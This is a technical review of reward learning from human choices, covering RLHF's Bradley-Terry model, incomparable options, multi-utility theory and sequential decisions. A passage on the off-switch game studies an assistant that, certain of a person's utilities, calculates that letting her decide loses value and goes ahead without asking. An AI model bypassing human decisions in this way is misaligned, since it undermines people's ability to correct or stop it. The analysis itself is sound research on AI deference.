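Even an observer who knows exactly how the gym-goer discounts cannot always work out what she would do if her plans were consistent. Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of the three types in environments that always end after a limited number of steps. They prove that in almost every such environment, every reward function has an alternative that leads to the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under a constant discount factor $\gamma$. The proof covers every $\gamma$ except the weight she gives to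 rewards one step away, which is 0.5. In some environments, the problem also arises at 0.5.

This result concerns ambiguity under a known model and does not show how large the error is in a typical case. Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three types best describes people, and what happens when the observer assumes the wrong discount function. Someone who wants to help the naïve person must also decide whether her plan to exercise or her decision to go home reflects what she really wants, which is a normative question that the mathematics does not resolve.

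### Learning biases from data

Some researchers have responded by building known biases into the behavioural model, including hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments with many biased models confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also showed that making the model more accurate reduces them. The second result is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems.

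A known bias can even make someone's rewards easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever the sizes of two rewards, so her choice does not show which reward she prefers. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer can learn more from her, but only if the observer knows she is an optimist.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that any list of biases depends on what psychologists have discovered so far, and an important one may be missing. A system could instead learn the biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this by training a model to imitate the person's planning. The model had to be a differentiable planner, which a computer can improve through many small adjustments. Learning the planner sometimes led to better inferences about the reward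 than assuming the wrong bias. But the loss from replacing an exact planner with a differentiable one was much larger than this gain. The paper recommends combining data with what is already known about human biases for the foreseeable future.

Better planners might reduce that loss, but they would still need normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an approach that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a biased person's behaviour. This starting point makes the approach more likely to find a sensible explanation than an absurd one. Another option is to learn the planner from tasks where the rewards are known. If someone is paid to reach a target, a researcher can see how her actions differ from the best ones. But the researcher has to assume that the person wants the money and little else, and that she makes similar mistakes when pursuing her own goals.

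### Assuming that people use limited thinking time well

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a more general assumption, called resource rationality. On this view, many apparent biases result from using limited time, memory and attention sensibly. Habits save the effort of planning, for instance, and people may share false information because checking everything would take too much attention. Researchers can use this assumption to predict new biases and then test whether people have them.

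Resource rationality also gives an observer a reason to reject some of the absurd explanations, because it assumes that people think in order to get what they want. This excludes planners that minimise reward or ignore it. The amount of thought required would not separate a planner that minimises $-R$ from one that maximises $R$, because it is exactly the same for both.

Resource rationality does not exclude the explanation on which a person is rewarded for exactly what she does, because she would then be perfectly rational and would hardly have to think. The observer could reject this explanation by also preferring reward functions that are easy to represent, since a list of the right action for every state would take a lot of memory. Armstrong and Mindermann objected that limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the explanation on which she wants nothing, but resource rationality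 already excludes that one. Together, the two assumptions could exclude all three absurd explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that their approach "may avoid" the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea, but thought it would be extremely difficult to show that human biases were the best use of limited thinking in the environments where people evolved. The idea would also require human goals to roughly match what evolution selects for, which they do not. This objection is weaker against a theory that only concerns how a person pursues her own goals today.

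Some ambiguity would remain even if the theory were true. Someone who takes the same route to work every day may like it, or she may be avoiding the effort of finding a better one. How long she thinks about a decision can help distinguish the two explanations, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend giving more weight to choices made after longer deliberation.

Some models use assumptions about limited planning to infer people's goals from failed plans and mistaken reasoning. Others use such assumptions to infer goals faster. These models can identify what someone was trying to do even when she failed, which a model of perfect rationality cannot. But they assume that she was trying to achieve something, so their success cannot by itself show that this assumption is correct.

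## Learning rewards from forced comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot with a reward model fitted to people's choices between two answers. Fitting that model also requires an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one implies that any two options can be compared. A variant called direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model, but Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that this variant links choices to rewards in the same way.

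### The Bradley-Terry model

That link is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When two options have equal rewards, people pick each one half the time. When the rewards differ by 1, people pick the option with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time, and when they differ by 3, people pick it 95 per cent of the time. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

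Rearranging the formula shows what the choices can reveal:

$$r(x) - r(y) = \log\frac{P(x \text{ over } y)}{1 - P(x \text{ over } y)}.$$

The right-hand side is the log odds of picking $x$. Comparisons between $x$ and $y therefore fix the difference between their rewards, and a chain of comparisons fixes the difference in reward between the options at its ends. Without such a chain, the difference is unknown. If people only compare answers to the same request, the rewards for each request have their own arbitrary zero. The data may show which of two recipes is better, but not whether a good recipe is better than a good poem.

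The scale of the rewards comes from an assumption about noise. One way to derive the model is to suppose that a person's impression of each option equals its reward plus a random error, and that she picks the option that makes the better impression. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, the model fixes the distribution of these errors in advance, which leaves only the additive constant undetermined. If the real errors were twice as large, rewards twice as large would produce the same choices. A big difference in reward therefore means that people choose consistently, not necessarily that they care a lot. If everyone always picked A+ over A, the best-fitting difference would be infinite, even if A+ were only slightly better.

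### How a preferential gap distorts the rewards

Suppose a person who has to choose picks A+ over A 95 per cent of the time, but splits her choices evenly between A and B, and between A+ and B. No reward function fits these choices exactly, because the even splits would require A and A+ to have equal rewards.

The developers can still find the rewards that fit best. If they set B's reward to 0, the symmetry of the record gives A+ some reward $d$ and A the reward $-d$. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With equally many comparisons of each pair, this means for A+ that

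$$\sigma(2d) + \sigma(d) = 0.95 + 0.5,$$

so $d$ is about 0.66. The predictions are as follows:

| Comparison | Her choices | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The fitted rewards understate her one clear preference and add two mild ones she does not have. A system that simply maximises these rewards will always choose A+ over B and B over A. Neither choice goes against her preferences, but the system has no sign that she could not rank the options in either pair, and no reason to ask her.

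Once B+ is added, the fitted rewards no longer distinguish a firm preference from a gap. Suppose she also picks B+ over B 95 per cent of the time and splits evenly whenever she compares a version of A with a version of B. With equal numbers of all six comparisons, the best fit gives A+ and B+ the same reward, and gives A and B the same lower reward. It therefore predicts that she will pick A+ 72.5 per cent of the time, whether the alternative is A or B.

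Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger neural network would help. Xing gives a general test: rewards can fit the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Going from A+ to A to B and back to A+, the sum is $2.94 + 0 + 0 = 2.94$. The size of the error also depends on how often the developers ask about each pair. If they compare A+ with A ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the prediction for A+ over B rises from 66 to 78 per cent, although her choices have not changed.

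### Ties and discarded answers

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) write in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that people who compare answers for AI alignment generally cannot say that two answers are incomparable. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) add in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that practical methods usually discard comparisons in which the person does not choose.

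Some datasets do record ties. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, 31 per cent of the 57,477 votes that Xing analysed were ties. He dropped them for his main analysis and got weaker results when he instead counted each tie as half a win for each side.

Adding a "tie" button would not solve the problem of gaps. Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties, but in these versions a tie is most likely when two rewards are equal. If a person usually declares a tie both between A and B and between A+ and B, such a model will again assign A and A+ about the same reward.

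### Forced choices in an assistance game

Benavoli and colleagues study what an AI assistant should do after learning from such choices. The assistant's only goal is to maximise the person's utility, which it has to infer from her choices. It then proposes an option $x$ to replace the status quo $o$. It can carry out $x$, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. This setup is a version of the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

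An assistant that is certain of a person's utilities should never defer to her if she makes random mistakes. Suppose it is sure that $x$ is worth 6 to her and $o$ is worth 5, and that she picks the better option 90 per cent of the time. Carrying out $x$ yields 6, but deferring yields only 5.9 on average. Deferring can be better when the assistant is uncertain. If $o$ is still worth 5 but $x$ is equally likely to be worth 8 or 3, carrying out $x$ yields 5.5 on average and deferring yields 6.25, because she will usually stop the assistant when $x$ is worth only 3.

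Benavoli and colleagues then consider a person who makes no mistakes but has two utility functions. When she has to choose between options that she cannot rank, she gives the first function a weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, and she draws $w$ afresh each time from a narrow distribution around some average $t$. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the advantages of $x$ over $y$ on the two functions. They prove that she picks $x$ with probability of about

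$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ measures how much her weight varies. The same formula describes someone with a single utility function who makes random errors, except that the errors grow with the conflict between the two functions.

For example, let the two functions be the scores for freedom and security, with $t = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$. With equal weights, A+ is ahead of both A and B by 0.5. She always picks A+ over A, which is no better on either score, but she picks A+ over B only about 71 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumes a single utility function will treat the other 29 per cent as mistakes. If it is certain that A+ is worth 0.5 more than B, it will calculate that letting her decide loses about 0.14 on average, and it will go ahead without asking. But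 she loses nothing by picking B, because B is not worse for her.

The proof assumes that her weight varies little, so she almost has a settled view of how much freedom is worth. If all weights between 0 and 1 were equally likely, she would pick A+ over B 56 per cent of the time, nearer to the even split in the earlier example. Benavoli and colleagues say that other ways of resolving a forced choice also make a rational person look irrational.

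They conclude that the current way of aligning AI systems is "flawed from the start". Their theorem supports a narrower claim, that forced choices stop the assistant from deferring only if it also has no uncertainty about the utilities. In 1,000 simulated cases with 30 noisy comparisons each, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of the utilities never deferred, unlike those that tracked their uncertainty. Each simulated person had one utility function, so the simulations test the claim about uncertainty but not the one about incomparability.

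If a rational person with several utility functions may answer "incomparable", she no longer seems to make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to her is then never dominated by acting alone or doing nothing, even for an assistant that is certain, so the assistant may defer but does not have to. They assume that she keeps the status quo unless $x$ is better. When $x$ and the status quo are incomparable, deferring therefore has the same result as doing nothing, and carrying out $x$ cannot be ranked against either.

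The reason for her answer matters too. If she says she cannot choose because two options are too close in value for her to tell apart, the assistant again does better not to defer if it is certain which one is better.

### Close, hidden or incomparable

Xing offers another explanation for even splits, which does not involve incomplete preferences at all. A comparison may be hard because two answers are about equally good, or because one contains a serious flaw that few people notice. He models the log odds of picking $x$ over $y$ as

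$$\eta + \beta\,\big(r^*(x) - r^*(y)\big),$$

where $r^*$ is the reward that a person would assign after careful thought. The multiplier $\beta$, which is at least zero, stands for how much attention she pays to the comparison. The term $\eta$ stands for her default answer, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the more familiar format. Both can differ from one pair to the next.

We cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults using choice probabilities. Whatever rewards and amounts of attention we assume, we can choose defaults that give the right log odds, much as a suitable planner can make any reward function fit any behaviour. Ruling out defaults helps only a little. Any rewards that are higher for the more popular option in each pair will still fit, and if choices between two options are evenly split, their rewards can differ by any amount as long as we assume nobody pays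 attention to that pair.

In the 95/50/50 example, B's reward could therefore be far above A+'s or far below A's. The person's choices would be the same whether she is unable to compare B with the others or is overlooking a large difference.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when most people are right about every pair. Suppose the true rewards of three answers are 2, 1 and 0. People pick the best answer over each of the others 60 per cent of the time, but they pick the middle one over the worst 88 per cent of the time because that difference is easy to see. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the middle answer the highest reward. Collecting more labels does not correct this error. In cases where more labels do make up for inattention, halving the attention roughly quadruples the number needed to find out which of two answers is better.

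Xing tested whether real votes fit any single set of rewards, using 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. Inconsistency around cycles made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5 per cent that chance alone would produce on average ($p = 0.008$). The misfit was small, though, as the best rewards lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, compared with about 0.10 in the 95/50/50 example. Xing also notes that the votes combine many people and requests, which can create cycles without any inattention. Gaps are another possible cause, so the test is evidence against a single reward but doesn't show what should replace it.

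His other dataset has known right answers. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Some people were six times as sensitive to the difference as others. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but response times varied with it. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing recommends recording response times in preference data. These times might expose some careless answers, but a person who cannot rank A and B may well hesitate as long as one who finds them equally good.

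Another ambiguity arises when some people's comparisons may be systematically wrong. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a reward together with a trust value for each person, which is negative if her answers should be reversed. Reversing all the rewards and trust values leaves every prediction unchanged, so the comparisons alone cannot determine which version is right. The researchers therefore have to assume that reliable people outnumber those who are systematically wrong. In simulations where this was true, their method found the right version about 99 per cent of the time.

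### Anchors

Fang and colleagues use a different kind of question to learn more about rewards. They start with a model in which the value of an answer varies from one judgement to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability of picking $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x) - r(y)}{\sqrt{s(x)^2 + s(y)^2}}\right).$$

Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, a model that gives each answer's reward a mean and a standard deviation can represent an answer that divides opinion. But multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons no longer determine even the scale of the rewards.

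The remedy is to ask about each answer separately whether its value exceeds two fixed thresholds, or anchors, which we might call "acceptable" and "good". Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the thresholds, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals the shares of people who say yes. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds at 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good", an answer that 84 per cent of people call acceptable and 50 per cent call good has a mean value of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69 per cent call it acceptable and 50 per cent still call it good, the mean stays at 1 but the standard deviation rises to 2. The method assumes that values are normally distributed, that everyone uses the same thresholds, and that the same values determine both judgements.

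Fang and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that two anchors recover both numbers. They also trained reward models on four datasets in which several people or AI judges had compared the same answers. After training on one of the datasets, MultiPref, a small model with anchors picked the preferred answer in RewardBench, a standard benchmark, 78 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Bradley-Terry and 73 for the normal model without anchors. On a second benchmark, however, a version with anchors scored 58.2 per cent, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3.

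The anchor labels in these tests came from other reward models and from language models used as judges. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about good answers that those models had already learned. It is also still unclear how consistently people would apply the thresholds.

A large standard deviation also differs from a gap. If B's value varies far more than A's, B wins about half the time against both A and A+, so the normal model can come close to the 95/50/50 pattern. But it cannot also fit B+, because for B+ to beat B reliably while both split evenly with A, A's value would have to vary far more than B's.

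### Letting people give four answers

Drago and colleagues let people say that they prefer the first option, prefer the second, are indifferent, or find the two incomparable. They assume that a person judges options by several objectives and that she finds two options incomparable because the objectives conflict. With two objectives, on which the first option is ahead by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, each answer gets a score:

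| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Prefers the first | $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$ |
| Prefers the second | $-(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$ |
| Indifferent | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\,\lvert\delta_1 - \delta_2\rvert/\sqrt{2} + \beta$ |

The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent how readily the person gives the last two answers, and $\gamma$ how sensitive she is to conflict. This model can represent the difference that forced choices don't reveal. If the objectives are freedom and security, preferring A+ scores 0.5 against both A and B, but "incomparable" scores $0.7\gamma + \beta$ against A and $6.4\gamma + \beta$ against B.

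The formula measures how uneven the advantages are, which is not quite the same as conflict. An option ahead by 10 on freedom and by 1 on security is better on both, so anyone who cares only about these two should find the choice easy. Yet if $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, "incomparable" scores 6.4 and preferring the better option scores only 5.5.

Learning is also harder when people can answer "incomparable" than when they are forced to choose. An "incomparable" answer shows that each option is better on some objective, but not which option is better on which objective. Two opposite explanations may fit the data equally well while anything halfway between them fits badly, so a learning algorithm that improves its estimate in small steps can get stuck at a poor one. Drago and colleagues prove that every model with a few natural properties has this problem when there are two or more objectives.

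Even with unlimited data, the four answers do not fully reveal the objectives. Drago and colleagues assume that the number of objectives is known and that each is a weighted sum of known features. With two objectives, the answers then determine both, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers. The sum of the objectives is always identifiable, so a system can find the best policy for someone who gives them equal weight, but calling A and B incomparable does not imply equal weight. Drago and colleagues illustrate these ambiguities in a simulated grid world. Using the method with people would also require distinguishing answers that reflect a real conflict from those caused by an unclear question or missing information, which the model does not do.

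## Representing incomplete preferences with several utility functions

A set of utility functions can represent the preferences of someone who cannot rank A against B, which no single utility function can do. The set represents her preferences if she ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set assigns the first at least as much utility as the second. Economists call this a multi-utility representation.

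Suppose she values a place at $w$ times its freedom score plus $1-w$ times its security score, and her tastes settle only that $w$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Each weight gives a different utility function. Utilities change in a straight line as $w$ changes, so it is enough to compare the places at the two ends of the range:

| Comparison | Difference in utility at $w = 0.4$ | Difference in utility at $w = 0.6$ | Result |
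|---|---|---|---|
| A+ minus A | 0.6 | 0.4 | She prefers A+ |
| B+ minus B | 0.4 | 0.6 | She prefers B+ |
| A minus B | −1.0 | 1.0 | Incomparable |
| A+ minus B | −0.4 | 1.4 | Incomparable |
| A minus B+ | −1.4 | 0.4 | Incomparable |
| A+ minus B+ | −0.8 | 0.8 | Incomparable |

On Broome's account of vagueness, no fact settles which weight is right. Here all the weights count, and when they rank two options differently, she definitely has no preference between them.

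### The multi-utility theorem

In 2004, Dubra and colleagues published a proof that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms lead to such a set if we drop completeness and keep the rest. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result for a finite number of outcomes and also credit Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells. A person's preferences over lotteries are reflexive and transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity if and only if there is a convex set $U$ of utility functions such that

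$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(o_i) \geq \sum_i q_i\,u(o_i) \quad \text{for every } u \in U,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are again the probabilities that $L$ and $M$ give to outcome $o_i$. Reflexivity means only that she ranks every lottery at least as high as itself. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Her preferences are complete exactly when one function is enough.

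The proof is mostly geometry. By independence, whether she accepts $L$ in place of $M$ depends only on the direction of the change in the outcomes' probabilities, not on its size. For example, if she accepts A+ in place of A, she also accepts a 1 per cent chance of that exchange. By transitivity, she accepts any combination of changes that she accepts separately. The acceptable changes therefore form a convex cone, and by continuity the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the overlap of all the half-spaces that contain it. Each half-space consists of the changes that do not lower the expected value of some utility function, so a change is acceptable exactly when it does not lower the expected value of any function in the set. For a person with complete preferences, the cone is a half-space.

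Different sets can represent the same preferences. Danan and colleagues give the exact condition, which is that $U$ and $V$ are equivalent if and only if

$$\mathrm{cl}\big(\mathrm{cone}(U) + \text{constants}\big) = \mathrm{cl}\big(\mathrm{cone}(V) + \text{constants}\big).$$

Here "cone" means all the positive multiples of the functions in a convex set, and "cl" adds any missing limits. We can multiply each function by its own positive number, add its own constant, and add or remove weighted averages of the other functions without changing the preferences they represent. In the example, the functions for $w = 0.4$ and $w = 0.6$ represent the same preferences as the whole range.

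All equivalent sets of utility functions imply the same acceptable exchanges. She would give up a point of security for at least 1.5 points of freedom, and a point of freedom for at least 1.5 points of security. Between these two rates, she cannot rank the exchange against the status quo. But because we can rescale each function separately, it is meaningless to say that her utility functions rate A higher by a certain amount on average, or that most of them rate it higher.

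Aumann's theory of 1962 uses one function instead of a set. The function $u$ respects her preferences, in that

$$L \succ M \implies \mathbb{E}_L[u] > \mathbb{E}_M[u], \qquad L \sim M \implies \mathbb{E}_L[u] = \mathbb{E}_M[u],$$

but the reverse implications can fail. The function with $w = 0.5$ is an example. An adviser who maximises it will never recommend an option when she prefers another that is available, which Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, regards as the main merit of Aumann's approach. But the adviser cannot recover her preferences from it. At $w = 0.5$, A+ is worth 0.5 more than A and also 0.5 more than B, although she prefers A+ only to A. The function with $w = 0.45$ respects her preferences equally well and ranks B above A.

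### Why continuity matters

The usual continuity axiom is too strong for incomplete preferences, because it requires a probability at which she is indifferent. Suppose one place scores 8 on both freedom and security and another scores 3 on both. A lottery that gives the better place with probability $q$ is worth $3 + 5q$ whatever the weight $w$, and A is worth $3 + 5w$. She prefers A if $q$ is at most 0.4 and the lottery if $q$ is at least 0.6. Between those values she has no preference, but she is not indifferent at any value of $q$.

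Dubra and colleagues' theorem instead requires her preferences to hold in the limit. If $L_n \succsim M_n$ for every $n$, and the lotteries $L_n$ and $M_n$ converge to $L$ and $M$, then $L \succsim M$ must hold.

Someone who puts freedom first and uses security only to break ties violates the continuity axiom. She prefers A+ to A, which is equally free but less secure. She also prefers a lottery between A and a freer place to A+, however small the chance of the freer place. As that chance shrinks to zero, the lottery approaches A, so continuity would require her to rank A at least as high as A+. Her preferences are complete, but no set of utility functions represents them, because every function that agrees with her choices between the lotteries and A+ must also rank A at least as high as A+.

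Benavoli and colleagues propose that an AI system should give shutdown instructions strict priority over all its other tasks, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh disobeying one. Their approach gives up continuity as well as completeness, and uses a ranked list of utility functions in which a later function matters only if the earlier ones are tied.

Even for people whose preferences satisfy some form of continuity, we have to choose how to treat ties. A place that scores 4.5 for freedom and 7 for security is worth as much as B at $w = 0.4$ and more than B at every higher weight. Under Dubra and colleagues' definition, she strictly prefers it to B. An adviser who maximised only the function for $w = 0.4$ might recommend B, against her preference.

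Evren avoids this by counting an option as strictly preferred only when every utility function gives it a strictly higher value. In his version, a strict preference between two lotteries remains after any small enough change to them. A theorem that David Schmeidler proved in 1971 implies that preferences can have both this property and the one that Dubra and colleagues assume only if they are complete or include no strict preferences at all. Evren's version also has a drawback, which is that an option no longer counts as strictly preferred if it is better under every weight except one, where it ties. He accepts this in exchange for being able to work with one function at a time.

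The right axiom is harder to find when there are infinitely many outcomes. Dubra and colleagues' proof covers prizes that form a compact metric space, such as sums of money between a fixed minimum and maximum. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) covers more general spaces, but leaves open whether requiring preferences to survive limits is always enough in those spaces to guarantee a representation by several utility functions.

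### Two rules for choosing

A set of utility functions does not determine what a person should choose when the functions rank her options differently. One rule, maximality, permits any option unless she prefers another available option to it. Another, E-admissibility, permits only options that are best under at least one of the functions.

The rules differ for compromises. Suppose her options are A, B and a place C that scores 5.4 for both freedom and security, so that C is worth 5.4 at every weight. A is worth only 5.0 at $w = 0.4$, and B is worth only 5.0 at $w = 0.6$, so she prefers neither to C, and maximality permits C. But A is worth more than 5.4 whenever $w$ is above 0.48, and B is worth more whenever $w$ is below 0.52. At every weight at least one of them is better than C, so E-admissibility forbids it. (If A+ and B+ were available, both rules would forbid C, since each of those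 places is worth at least 5.6 at every weight.)

The best argument against choosing C is that she could toss a coin between A and B. The toss is worth

$$\tfrac12(3 + 5w) + \tfrac12(8 - 5w) = 5.5$$

at every weight, so she prefers it to C. Evren proves that the two rules permit the same options whenever she can also choose any lottery over them, provided that her set of functions is convex and we define strict preference in his way.

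Evren gives the example of Klaus, an academic who must book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether the speaker prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in meat, another specialises in vegetarian food, and a third serves both but less well. Klaus cannot rank any two of the three. Suppose the speaker values the right specialist at 1 and the wrong one at 0. If the speaker values the mixed restaurant at less than 1/2, Klaus does better on average by tossing a coin between the specialists than by booking the mixed restaurant, whichever food the speaker prefers.

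Someone who prefers C might reply that a coin toss cannot give her anything she prefers to C, because she will end up living in A or B and cannot rank either against C. This reply has some force for a person choosing where to live, because she has to live with the result. It has less force for Klaus, who lacks information about the speaker but knows that choosing at random gives either kind of speaker a better prospect.

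An observer who asks only about pairs of options cannot tell which rule a person follows, because both rules permit her to choose either option from any pair of A, B and C. The rules differ only when she chooses from all three. If she follows E-admissibility, she then rejects C even though she prefers neither A nor B to it. This violates the axiom that Eliaz and Ok use to detect indecision, which assumes that people reject an option only in favour of something they prefer.

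### The opaque-box puzzle

A person can also seem to have a preference between gambles over options she cannot rank. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes a person who cannot rank two items, even if one of them comes with an extra dollar. A coin toss decides which item goes into which of two opaque boxes, and someone adds a dollar to the right-hand box. She knows all this but cannot see inside the boxes. Hare asks whether she may take the left box.

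With the places to live, and an improvement that turns A into A+ and B into B+ instead of the dollar, the possibilities are as follows:

| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | B | A+ |
| Tails | A | B+ |

Under every utility function in the set, the right box has an expected utility of $\tfrac12(4+4w) + \tfrac12(8-4w) = 6$ and the left box has 5.5, so she should take the right box. This holds whatever the range of weights, because any function that ranks A+ above A and B+ above B gives the right box a higher expected utility. Hare leans towards this answer and defends a rule he calls prospectism, which permits an action if it has the highest expected utility under some way of completing her preferences. This is E-admissibility applied to every utility function consistent with her preferences.

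Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think she may take either box. She is choosing between B and A+ if the coin landed heads, and between A and B+ if it landed tails. She has no preference in either case, and she knows that looking inside the boxes would not give her one. They defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits an action if its result is no worse than those of the alternatives in every possible state of the world, and so permits taking the left box.

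Hare argues mainly by comparing the puzzle with a game that has only one box, which contains A or B depending on a coin toss. The chooser can take the box with or without the dollar. Obviously she should take the dollar, since she then has equal chances of the two improved items instead of the two original ones. In the puzzle, the right box offers the same chances as taking the dollar, and the left box offers the same chances as declining it. So if only chances matter, she should take the right box.

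Bales and colleagues deny that only chances matter. In the one-box game, taking the dollar leaves her with something she prefers whichever way the coin landed, and in the two-box game it does not. They also replace the coin with a die, so that A is in the right box only if the die shows a particular number. In the one-box game she should still take the dollar, but with two boxes Hare's rule now permits either choice. In the example with places to live, the right box is then worth 1.1 more than the left at $w = 0.4$ but 0.1 less at $w = 0.6$. Bales and colleagues find this odd, because the case for taking the dollar seemed not to depend on the exact odds. But the die gives the left box a five-in-six chance of containing A, so a person who takes it may be giving up the dollar for better odds of A, whereas with a fair coin she gets nothing in return.

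Hare also argues that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and that she has no reason to take the left one. Bales and colleagues reply with a case in which this way of counting reasons goes wrong. A charity offers someone whose house has burnt down a voucher for a suit shop (A) or a casual clothes shop (B), again in two boxes:

| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Casual voucher and a suit | Suit-shop voucher, a suit and a dollar |
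| Tails | Suit-shop voucher | Casual voucher and a dollar |

Each box offers a half chance of each voucher and a half chance of a suit, and only the right-hand box contains a dollar. But the person very strongly prefers a suit together with casual clothes to everything else, and only the left-hand box can give her that, so she should take it. This shows that we cannot evaluate the dollar separately from what comes with it. The example is consistent with Hare's rule, which compares complete outcomes and would also favour the left-hand box.

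Anyone who permits choosing the left box in the original puzzle must deny either transitivity or that two options with the same chances of the same outcomes are equally good. To see why, imagine a third box that contains A if the coin landed heads and B if it landed tails. The right box is better than the third box however the coin landed. The third box and the left box offer the same chances of the same places, so it is natural to regard them as equally good. By transitivity, the right box is then better than the left. *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops the puzzle into an impossibility result, according to which no decision theory for incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints.

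The theorem about sets of utility functions cannot settle the dispute, because it represents every option as a lottery. This assumes that two options with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are the same option, which Bales and colleagues reject.

### Sequences of decisions

In a Markov decision process, we can replace the single reward for each step with a list of rewards, one for each thing the person cares about. Adding up each kind of reward separately gives a vector-valued return. For example, if she chooses where to live for two years, each year's reward could be a pair of scores for freedom and security. If she does not discount the second year, her return is the pair of two-year totals.

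Spending both years in C then gives her a return of (10.8, 10.8). A year in A and a year in B give (11, 11), which is better at every weight. So although maximality permits C each year, she ranks living there for both years below splitting them between A and B. Splitting the years combines A and B as the coin toss did, except that she gets both instead of a chance of each.

E-admissibility does not prevent such losses if she applies it to each year separately. Suppose she can choose between A and B+ in the first year, and between A+ and B in the second. A is best if $w$ is above 0.56, and B is best if $w$ is below 0.44. E-admissibility therefore permits her to choose A and then B, which gives her (11, 11), although B+ and then A+ would have given her (12, 12). This is the opaque-box puzzle with years in place of the two sides of the coin. The inferior option is harder to defend here because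 she lives through both years and ends up with less freedom and less security. She can avoid the loss, much as she can avoid a money pump, by comparing whole plans or by using the same weight throughout.

Fixing a weight turns the list of rewards into an ordinary reward function, and standard methods can then find the best policy. A system can repeat this for different weights and show the person the resulting policies instead of choosing a weight for her.

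Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, start further back, with a person who ranks some pairs of whole histories (or "trajectories") and leaves others unranked. They ask how many utility functions it takes to reproduce her ranking, so that she ranks one history at least as high as another exactly when every function does. The answer is the ranking's order dimension, the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on exactly the comparisons she makes. If the four places stand for four histories, two rankings are enough:

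| History | Score in one ranking | Score in the other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| A+ | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| B+ | 4 | 2 |

Both scores are higher for A+ than for A and for B+ than for B, and they disagree about every other pair.

Finding the smallest set of functions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for all large cases. Drago and colleagues give a quicker method that may use more functions than necessary. It uses as many functions as there are histories in the largest group in which the agent cannot rank any two against each other.

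These scores are only ordinal, which causes trouble when a policy's results are uncertain. If a policy leads to A+ or B with equal chances, its average scores are both 2.5, so it is incomparable with A, which has scores of 1 and 3. Raising the second score of A+ from 4 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four histories unchanged, but the policy's averages become 2.5 and 5.5, so it is now preferred to A. Her ranking of histories alone therefore does not determine which policies she prefers. Drago and colleagues also define a way of comparing policies that uses only her ranking of the histories.

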